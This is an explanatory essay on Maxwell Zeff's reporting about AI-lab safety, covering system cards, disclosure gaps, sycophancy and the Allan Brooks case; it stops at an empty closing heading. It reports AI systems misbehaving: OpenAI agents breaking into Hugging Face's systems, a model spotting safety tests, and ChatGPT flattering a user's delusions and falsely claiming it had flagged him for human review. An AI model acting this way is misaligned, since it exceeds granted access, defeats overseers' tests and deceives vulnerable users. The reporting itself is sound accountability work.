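# Maxwell Zeff's reporting on AI lab safety: themes, methods and influence

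## Zeff's beat, sources and stance toward the labs

Maxwell Zeff is a technology journalist who covers the companies that build artificial intelligence. He worked for Gizmodo and then TechCrunch, which reports mainly on start-ups, and has written for WIRED since November 2025. His work matters to people who follow AI safety because these companies (the "labs") run many of the safety tests on their own models and largely decide how much of the results to publish. Outsiders learn the rest from leaks, resignations, independent research and companies' answers to reporters. Zeff's safety stories mostly cover competition that weakens the labs' promises, gaps in what they disclose, harm to chatbot users, and doubts about claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

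Zeff came to this beat through general and business news. According to *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer* (Roush, 2024), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, he graduated from the University of Massachusetts, interned at Bloomberg News and Connecticut Public Broadcasting, and worked at MSNBC as a production assistant. TechCrunch hired him in July 2024 to cover consumer news and AI. On 13 November 2025 WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, told staff that Zeff would cover the business of AI from San Francisco. In the memo, which Roush (2025) reprinted in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*, Barrett added that Zeff had covered AI policy and content moderation at Gizmodo and had written some of Bloomberg's first stories on the Silicon Valley Bank crisis. He also called Zeff "well-sourced". Editors tend to praise new hires, but Zeff's run of scoops that year makes the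 description believable.

Zeff's business beat determines which safety stories he finds. Of roughly two dozen posts he put on the social network Bluesky between January and November 2025, three are directly about safety. The others cover topics such as Elon Musk's bid for OpenAI, the revenues of coding start-ups, Meta's plans for AI-generated adverts and a scheme to charge AI companies for scraping websites. Safety tends to come up in connection with a product launch, a reorganisation or somebody's departure. This business focus probably gives him access to executives who would be slower to return a call from a safety specialist.

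### System cards and what their absence means

Much safety reporting relies on system cards, also called model cards. These are developers' reports on a model's capabilities, the safety tests they ran and the risks they know about, usually published when the model is released. The cards can be long enough that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 155*, mentions devoting two posts to the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before writing a third on benchmarks and reactions.

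One passage from Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gives an idea of what these cards contain. The programmer Simon Willison copied it onto his weblog in October 2025. For earlier models, Anthropic had reported results from three families of contrived scenarios that tested whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company chose not to give the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked during the scenarios that they looked like tests, and Anthropic no longer trusted its behavior there as a guide to how it would act in a real emergency. Without the card, an outsider would have struggled to learn that the tests existed, or that they had stopped working properly on this model and why.

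This is why a reporter can treat a missing card as news. On 15 April 2025 Zeff reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-4.1 without one, although it had published cards for most of its earlier models. Zeff did not need a leak, because anyone could confirm that the card did not exist, and OpenAI had to give some reason. Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer who linked to the article the same day, did not want to overreact but found the omission "a little concerning". He thought the cards were imperfect but worth having.

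A missing card is evidence that a company hasn't disclosed its results, but only weak evidence that it skipped testing, because it may have run its usual tests and kept the results private. A published card doesn't settle much about safety either, since the developer picks the tests and writes up the findings.

OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 was that it was not a frontier model. A frontier model is one among the most capable of its time, but companies and laws define the category differently, so developers have plenty of room to decide which of their models qualify. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. That might make it a frontier model when compared with OpenAI's previous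 products, but perhaps not when compared with the best model on the market. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card even for Claude Mythos, which it was withholding from the public and giving only to selected partners, as Willison noted at the time. Mythos was plainly a frontier model, so the case doesn't tell us whether GPT-4.1 needed a card, but it does show a developer treating the card as something it owes to people who cannot use the model.

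### Where the stories come from

OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1 is a company statement, the most common material on this beat. A statement records what a company was willing to say publicly on a given day, and reporters can hold the company to it later. OpenAI's statement alone doesn't show whether the reason it gave was the real one.

Companies are more believable when they publish things that embarrass them. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical account of the previous month's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's own agents had got into outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) picked out two details. A monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff had decided that the evaluation could continue. An internal team had seen an agent using the same improvised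 message board a month earlier. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent these details, but it still chose what to include, which is one reason reporters look for other kinds of evidence.

Interviews let a reporter raise questions that a press release would leave out. On 22 May 2025 Zeff posted about an exchange with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at a company event. Amodei had claimed that current models hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) less than people do. Zeff asked him whether hallucination stood in the way of AGI. Amodei argued that it did not and said he saw no "hard blocks" on what AI could achieve. Readers learn from the exchange what the head of a leading lab is prepared to defend in public, which is useful when he later asks for money or regulation. Checking his comparison with people would require knowing which people and questions were used and who scored the answers,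 details an interview rarely covers.

Zeff also quotes former employees by name. When Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published an analysis of a user's troubled conversation with ChatGPT on 2 October 2025, he told Zeff he was "really concerned" by how the company had handled the user's requests for support. Because Adler is named, readers can weigh his experience and possible grudges, and he risks his reputation if he is wrong. But a former employee's inside knowledge ends when he leaves. After that he is a well-informed outsider, and his view of the company's current procedures needs checking against the company's own account.

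One advantage of outside studies is that other people can repeat the analysis, at least where the data are public. On 1 May 2025 Zeff reported on one such study of LM Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking of models, and labs like to advertise a high place on it. Researchers at the AI company Cohere led the study and claimed that LM Arena had helped a select group of labs, including Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, to game the ranking. Zeff also sought comment from Ion Stoica, a co-founder of LM Arena, who told him that the study was full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis".

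Cohere sells language models and competes with the companies that its researchers said had benefited, while Stoica was defending an organisation he helped to found. Neither interest settles who was right. Stoica's two phrases, as Zeff's post gives them, don't help much either, because they don't identify a wrong number or a faulty step. The post establishes that LM Arena contested the study, but to judge the dispute a reader would have to compare the study with LM Arena's detailed objections.

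Reporters prize internal messages as evidence of what happens inside a company because the people who wrote them were addressing colleagues and cannot easily disown the text. Zeff's late 2025 WIRED story on departures from OpenAI's economic research team, *OpenAI has become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms*, drew on two such messages. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* attributes researcher Tom Cunningham's parting message to sources cited by WIRED, whereas WIRED itself had seen the Slack message in which the executive Jason Kwon replied. That makes Kwon's message slightly stronger evidence, because a reporter who has the text can get the tone and context right, while one who hears about it from somebody else depends on that person's memory and choice of extracts. Either way, a message shows what its writer wanted colleagues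 to believe, and senior people at these companies must by now half expect a leak when they write to staff.

The same story relied on four unnamed people close to the situation. Other outlets retold it, including eWeek and Gizmodo (*OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*), but both accounts rest on WIRED's reporting, so neither independently confirms it.

Many of Zeff's scoops rely on unnamed insiders, whose claims vary a lot in how easily anyone can check them. On 30 August 2025 he reported that an executive had left Meta's new superintelligence group after two months, and that researchers there complained about the poor quality of data from Scale AI, a supplier with close ties to the group's leader, Alexandr Wang. Meta or the executive could quickly confirm the departure. The complaint may be accurate, or it may be the view of a few people who prefer a rival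 supplier, and readers can't tell which without knowing who was talking. *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, a later story Zeff wrote for WIRED, also combines a departure with an account, from sources, of a dispute over research direction in which OpenAI sided with its chief scientist. The departure is more certain than the explanation for it, which comes from people who may have taken a side.

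Sometimes he says even less about his sources. In his post of 5 September 2025 about the reorganisation of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which shapes how the company's models talk to people, his only sourcing is the phrase "TechCrunch has learned".

In November 2026 Axios, working independently of Zeff, interviewed more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that, according to these people, some staff fear that internal systems are becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and suspect that their leaders care more about winning the race. Zeff's sources have described the same kind of unease, and it is unlikely to be invented if two newsrooms have heard it. But the interviews don't show how common it is, because people who talk to reporters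 are not a random sample of staff. Axios's own sources also disagreed, and some were confident that humans would always be able to control the models.

Zeff openly invites lab employees to contact him, listing his username for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, on his Bluesky profile so that they can write to him without using a company account. Encryption protects messages in transit, but it doesn't stop an employer from working out who had access to published information, and sources can lose their jobs. *OpenAI Ousts Three Safety Researchers for Allegedly Mishandling 'Sensitive Information'* (Wright, 2026) reported that the company confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three members of its safety team. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. The allegation did not involve the press,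 but it gives lab employees who saw what happened a reason to insist on anonymity, which leaves readers with weaker evidence.

### His own judgements and other people's

Zeff's posts are short, and most of the strong language in them comes from the people he quotes. "Really concerned" is Adler's phrase and "questionable analysis" is Stoica's. When Meta changed how it trained its chatbots to talk to teenagers in August 2025, Zeff put the company's word for the changes, "interim", in quotation marks without comment. He is also fairly even-handed, using the mildly distancing verb "claims" for an executive and for critics. Amodei "claims" that models hallucinate less than people, and the Cohere-led study "claims" that LM Arena helped the big labs.

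The clearest exception is his post on GPT-4.1. After reporting that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for the model, he asked what the company's "excuse" was and then gave it. "Excuse" implies that the explanation is poor, where "reason" would have been neutral, and the post's only support for that judgment is that OpenAI had published such reports for most earlier models. He could have argued the point by noting how loosely companies use the word "frontier", but he didn't do so in the post. He did state OpenAI's position accurately in the next sentence, which gave readers the information they needed to disagree with him.

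Zeff was already sceptical of LM Arena before the Cohere-led study came out. On 8 April 2025, about three weeks earlier, he wrote that nobody would ever want a chatbot that talked like the version of Meta's Llama 4 that had scored well on the ranking. He still got Stoica's response to the study's accusation and put it in his announcement of the article, where people who never opened it would see the rebuttal. This seems the best single piece of evidence that he doesn't let his scepticism determine whose responses he includes.

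He can be favourable too. After Google's developer conference in May 2025, he judged the company's pitch for AI-enabled search "much more convincing" than its launch the year before of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, and said the new search would probably have larger implications for the web. His verdict on OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, in February 2025 was mixed. He thought it needed too much help from the user to count as autonomous, but that it showed where things were heading. He was harder on Meta that spring, calling its planned advertising tool a "black box" and complaining that AI "slop" was filling its platforms. These read like a reviewer's opinions of products and presentations, and it would be a stretch to infer a settled hostility to the labs from them.

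Zeff sometimes blurs the line between his own views and his sources'. In a post of 19 March 2025, he wrote that current models "still struggle with creativity" and that some experts see this as a key obstacle to superintelligence. He makes the first claim himself, without a source, but a quick reader could easily credit the experts with both.

Nearly all of this wording dates from his time at TechCrunch. The WIRED stories on Cunningham and Tworek circulated widely through the news aggregator Techmeme. Techmeme's editors write their own headlines, so the careful "sources say" in those headlines doesn't reliably show whether Zeff's tone changed when he moved to WIRED.

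## Competition and gaps in safety disclosure

Zeff's reporting on OpenAI, first at TechCrunch and then at WIRED, fits an argument that critics often make about why AI labs disclose less than they promised. His posts don't set the argument out in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Labs release models quickly because each fears falling behind its rivals.
2. Safety tests take time, and so do the reports on them, and either can hold up a launch.
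3. The labs' promises to test and report are voluntary, and nobody punishes a lab for breaking one.
4. So a lab in a hurry will test less, publish late or publish nothing.

Some evidence supports each premise, but it is harder to show that competition, rather than something else, explains why a particular report was late or missing.

Fortune (2024) cited people familiar with the situation who said OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The revision is unusually direct evidence that competition can affect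 a safety decision, because OpenAI wrote it into its own rules. But it concerns release, and a company could relax its release rules while still reporting every test result.

### Promises without penalties

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, and to publish reports on the models' capabilities, limits and safety tests. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the commitments carried no penalties and that nobody set up a way to monitor them.

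Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because it could have done the work without publishing evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly.

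The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, several of which were racing hardest to build the best models. One might expect them to score worst if competition were the main cause of weaker disclosure. But large developers have more staff to write reports, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't build models. The scoring also stops just before the cases Zeff covered in 2025, so it doesn't show whether the leading labs were getting worse.

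The commitments never covered every model. In July 2023 they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. Zeff called the reason for the omission an "excuse". A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, gave that reason, according to the opening of the TechCrunch story that AllSides (2025) excerpted.

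OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is stronger than it sounds. In answers to questions for CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, the company pointed to a 2023 blog post in which it had promised to prioritise safety testing only for models beyond the "current industry frontier", the same wording as the original White House commitments. That promise probably did not cover GPT-4.1. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks earlier, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that it had topped the LMArena ranking. OpenAI also argued that its own reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. So it is hard to say that OpenAI broke its 2023 promise, although it did depart from its usual practice.

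The critics' better point was that a model can be risky without being the best on the market. OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and Kahn and Nolan note that the company's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks below its threshold for withholding a model. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, made a narrower complaint. He accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer has trained further) needed testing, but he wanted OpenAI to say more clearly that it had backed away from an earlier commitment to test them.

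Later that month SplxAI, a company whose business is testing AI systems for weaknesses, ran its own tests. Its researchers set up a chatbot as a financial adviser, gave it 11 security rules, and ran it through more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

The comparison favoured the older model, because the researchers had written the instructions for GPT-4o. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording didn't help, but the team got better results after spending four or five hours writing new instructions that followed OpenAI's guidance. The comparison is better evidence of what happens when a business swaps one model for another than of how dangerous GPT-4.1 is in general. Still, many businesses were likely to make that swap, and a system card could have warned them.

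On 14 May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, a launch Zeff covered in *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). It also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test scores for its models. eWeek reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on a test of refusing unsafe requests and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). On StrongReject, a set of jailbreaks from academic research, it scored 0.23, worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini. Developers had been able to build on the model for a month before OpenAI published that score. None of the scores eWeek listed concerns biological weapons or other severe risks, so they don't show whether GPT-4.1 had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

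The hub makes it less likely that OpenAI skipped the GPT-4.1 card for lack of time. If the company could publish a page of scores within a month, it could probably have written a short card too, perhaps a little late. Its refusal looks more like a policy about which products get a card. Competition may have encouraged that policy, but the GPT-4.1 story doesn't show that it did.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

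Google's conduct that spring fits the argument better. TechCrunch reported in April that Google was releasing Gemini models faster than it was publishing safety reports on them. Zeff did not claim the article in his Bluesky posts from the period, so it is safer to credit the outlet than him. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, agreed in an interview with TechCrunch that the pace of releases had to do with keeping up with rivals. An executive has little reason to invent that, and it directly supports the argument's first premise.

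Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a card was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

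Part of Google's explanation was that it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. In April it was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", even as it made the model widely available to American college students. Google itself chose the label that determined when it had to publish a report, as OpenAI did with "frontier".

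Google had less room for this than OpenAI did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough for the White House commitments to apply. Google had also agreed to a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, and at a Seoul summit in May 2024 it promised to publish its models' capabilities and risk assessments and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in the assessments. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote make no exception for experimental models, but they also set no deadline. Google called the suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", and on a generous reading it was keeping its promises later than critics expected.

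In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of a "breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable. Both changes would close the gap that the "experimental" label had opened. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, something it had declined to say in April.

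Publishing a safety report late is a smaller failing than testing late. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the thin model card suggested that Google hadn't finished testing. He said Google might instead have finished but now be withholding results until a model's full release. Google said that it had tested the model before launch. If so, competition delayed only the report. The full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers tests for dangerous capabilities and automated attempts to provoke harmful answers, but it appeared about three months after people began using the model.

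That delay matters partly because people who try a new model before its report comes out can't assume that it is at least as safe as the last one. In Google's internal tests, a sibling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced more unsafe text (up by 4.1%) and more unsafe image captions (up by 9.6%) than the version before it, according to OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025).

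### OpenAI's economists and Jerry Tworek

Zeff's December 2025 Wired story *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* is about the company's economists rather than a model launch. Four unnamed sources claimed that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, including Tom Cunningham's in September. In his farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

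Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, addressed the concerns on Slack after Cunningham left. He wrote that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that because it was putting AI into the world, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that researchers should offer solutions along with the problems they find, or he may have been politely telling them to hold back bad news. In the passage eWeek quotes, he neither confirms nor denies that managers had blocked any papers.

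OpenAI's public denial is also inconclusive. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, but a growing team can still avoid unwelcome findings. Some of WIRED's sources thought OpenAI preferred to promote good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. A list of papers that staff proposed and managers shelved would be much better evidence for either side. The most useful on-the-record support comes from Miles Brundage, who said when he left OpenAI in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. The economists had been part of his group, but his complaint wasn't specifically about economics.

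If the allegation is true, OpenAI had a commercial motive for saying less that was unrelated to speed. Anthropic competes for many of the same customers, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of white-collar work. Competition alone can't explain why one company would play down job losses while the other stresses them. Anthropic's warnings may also serve its interests. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation.

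The departure of Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's vice-president of research, in January 2026 fits the argument even less well. Zeff's sources described a dispute with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, over research direction. Nothing in their account, as Techmeme summarised it, concerns safety or disclosure, although rivalry might push a company towards work that produces results sooner. It would be a mistake to count Tworek among the people who left over safety.

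A clearer conflict between safety and revenue emerged the following month. CNN (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. This doesn't prove she was fired for her opposition, but the disagreement itself was about safety.

### Other reasons to publish less

A company might also keep a report short because a detailed account of a model's dangers could help someone sue it later or misuse the model now. Neither OpenAI nor Google gave this reason in its published statements about the missing cards, but the Seoul commitments allow something similar by letting companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. This is a reasonable explanation for a thin report but a poor one for a late report, because most such details would be just as sensitive three weeks after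 launch.

Politics had also changed by the spring of 2025. Nolan and Kahn note that the Trump administration had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and that Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety. The 2023 commitments remained in place, but companies had less reason to fear complaints from Washington if they ignored them. The labs may have published late because they had less to lose by doing so, even if competition was no fiercer than a year earlier.

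OpenAI's later record counts against the view that competition steadily erodes disclosure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a comparison of documents from five leading developers, found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety section, with tests by several outside organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models, one of them a smaller version for free users. It presented these mainly as better at natural conversation, so it might have argued that they weren't frontier models either. In a sample of 100 model cards, however, the *Atlas* found technical information in more than 90%, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half.

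### Slowing down in 2026

Reporters other than Zeff covered events in 2026 that test a stronger version of the argument, that a lab in a race can't stop. In August OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend), as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Around the start of October it shelved the launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. So OpenAI was willing at least twice to lose time to its rivals for the sake of safety.

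In between, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI decided to delay its stock-market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Their calls roughly fit the competition argument, since a company that could slow down alone without much disadvantage would have less need to ask others to join it. But such calls are easy to make. Anthropic and OpenAI were making the most capable systems at the time, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), so a general slowdown might also have protected their lead.

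The same NPR report describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies and accused them of "gambling with our lives". He feared that nobody would learn to control AI in time "if we keep racing". His warning supports the claim that labs feel pressure to move fast, but it does not address what they publish.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October bears more closely on disclosure because he had led transparency work on its safety team. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

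OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Its decision to shelve Astra that same week makes the reply somewhat more credible, though a company that rushed its earlier work could still catch a bad model at the last moment. Robinson's essay is good evidence that someone close to OpenAI's safety work thought its launch schedule left too little time for care. But in the passages that Constantin and Chen quote, Robinson doesn't say that OpenAI delayed or withheld a particular safety report to beat a rival.

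## Harm to chatbot users and doubts about AGI claims

Zeff's stories about chatbot users deal with harm to particular people, which is easier to document than a lab's reasons for withholding a report. Between 29 August and 2 October 2025 he published three of them, covering Meta's changes for teenagers, OpenAI's reorganisation of the team that shapes its models' personality, and Steven Adler's analysis of what ChatGPT had told a user named Allan Brooks.

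### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Brooks went without food and sleep and emailed safety officials across North America. This was a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a chatbot repeatedly reinforces a user's false beliefs. It lasted about three weeks, until another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him see that the discovery wasn't real.

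The New York Times reported the case first. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* credits Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who analysed 300 hours of the conversation for the newspaper. Adler then obtained the transcripts, about a million words long, and studied them with Brooks's permission.

Adler used classifiers, automated tools that label text, to measure how far ChatGPT had gone along with Brooks. OpenAI had developed them for research with MIT and released them publicly. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness". Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Adler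 wrote that if OpenAI had been using its own tools, "the concerning signs were there".

Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. ChatGPT probably agrees with people in most ordinary conversations too, often because they are right, so a fair comparison would need the same classifiers' scores for normal chats. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), the paper from the MIT collaboration, describes automated classifiers as "imperfect", though efficient for studying use at scale. OpenAI would also need a threshold that caught Brooks's conversation without flagging every chat in which ChatGPT praised a user's work. But Adler's main complaint doesn't depend on the exact figures. He thought OpenAI had a way to spot conversations like this one and wasn't using it to intervene. He was inferring this from outside the company, although his four years of working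 there make his inference better than most people's.

The evidence about ChatGPT's false promises is stronger because it doesn't depend on a classifier. Once Brooks suspected that ChatGPT had misled him, he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. The transcript shows ChatGPT replying that his words had triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag" and that staff would review the session. The chatbot could neither trigger a human review nor detect whether an automatic system had flagged anything. It was so insistent that Adler wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability after he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it hadn't. He described this exchange to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

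OpenAI's human support staff didn't help Brooks either. He told them that ChatGPT "had a severe psychological impact on me" and sent them excerpts from the conversation. Most of their replies were generic, and in one they explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler found that support staff didn't pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

Adler's main quotation in Zeff's story was about support, and he called OpenAI's handling of it "evidence there's a long way to go". Adler had already published the facts behind that judgement, so the interview added little evidence about the case. Its value was in putting a former insider's criticism on the record the day the analysis came out, and Landymore then picked it up. Nolan's interview about two weeks later produced more, including the story of Adler's question to OpenAI and his view that the problems aren't "intrinsic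 to AI".

Adler proposed fairly modest fixes. He wanted companies to stop their chatbots from misleading users about what they can do, put people trained to handle traumatic cases on support teams, and use the safety tools they already have. He also wanted chatbots to nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats, which is the best argument for the nudge. The MIT collaboration found that longer use correlated with worse well-being, but this is weaker evidence, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots for longer. Brooks's escape also fits the proposal, because his chat with Gemini presumably didn't already contain weeks of praise for his theory.

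OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had been using an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since worked with mental health experts to improve the chatbot's responses to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and suggesting breaks. Some outside evidence supports this. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with a simulated user who had symptoms of psychosis. The newer ChatGPT model and Anthropic's Claude were more restrained, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, as 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reported. Gemini had helped Brooks but did poorly in this test, which is a good reason not to rank chatbots on a single conversation. OpenAI's statement to Nolan didn't address its support team, whose failure Adler had stressed to Zeff.

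### How common the problem is

The Brooks case shows that a chatbot can draw a person with no known mental illness into a serious delusion, and that several safeguards can fail at once. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the available counts don't help much. Nolan cites researchers who found at least 17 reported cases, which leaves out any that never became public. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Platformer, searched 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the user seemed to believe delusional claims. Because people choose which chats to post, this sample can't give a rate for ordinary users.

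There is better evidence that sycophancy is widespread. Stanford (2026) described a study in which researchers gave 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful or illegal conduct. They also wrote 2,000 prompts based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing cases in which most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Every model took the user's side more often than people did. So the trait isn't peculiar to OpenAI, but siding with someone in a quarrel with a flatmate is very different from encouraging a belief that civilisation's computers are about to fail. The study makes Brooks's experience easier to understand but does not measure how many people have shared it.

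OpenAI holds most of the data that could answer the question and chooses what to release. In an October 2025 blog post, it claimed that its work on sensitive conversations was succeeding. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's argument that AI companies tend to publish material suggesting "they are on top of mental health impacts".

Lawsuits may eventually reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over records that no reporter could get. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are still accusations, and a court would have to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the harm, which is harder to determine than whether its messages were sycophantic.

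### Meta's teenagers and OpenAI's Model Behavior team

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal standards had permitted its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Zeff reported on the company's response about two weeks later, writing that Meta was changing how it trained the chatbots so that they couldn't have inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers. His post called the earlier investigation a "bombshell report" but didn't name Reuters.

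Blame is also easier to assign than in the Brooks case, because people at Meta had written down and approved the rule that caused the problem. Nobody has produced an OpenAI rule telling ChatGPT to endorse delusions, and that behaviour may well have been an unwanted result of training. A company can withdraw a written rule quickly, but retraining a model is less certain to work. Meta's announcement wasn't evidence that its new training had worked, and somebody would have to test the chatbots from teenagers' accounts to find out.

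A week after the Meta story, Zeff reported that OpenAI was moving its Model Behavior team closer to the core development of its models. Joanne Jang, who had founded the team, was leaving it to start OAI Labs, a unit that would work on "novel interactions" between people and AI. The Model Behavior team's work includes dealing with sycophancy, and the move might have allowed staff to do so earlier in a model's training. It might also have left the team less independent, just as it lost its founder. Zeff's post gives no reason to prefer either reading, and the behaviour of later models would be better evidence than the reorganisation itself. Landymore was unimpressed a month later, writing that OpenAI had supposedly made ChatGPT less sycophantic and then made it sycophantic again. Many users enjoy being agreed with, so a company competing for them has a reason to be careful about reducing sycophancy.

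### What the AGI sceptics doubted

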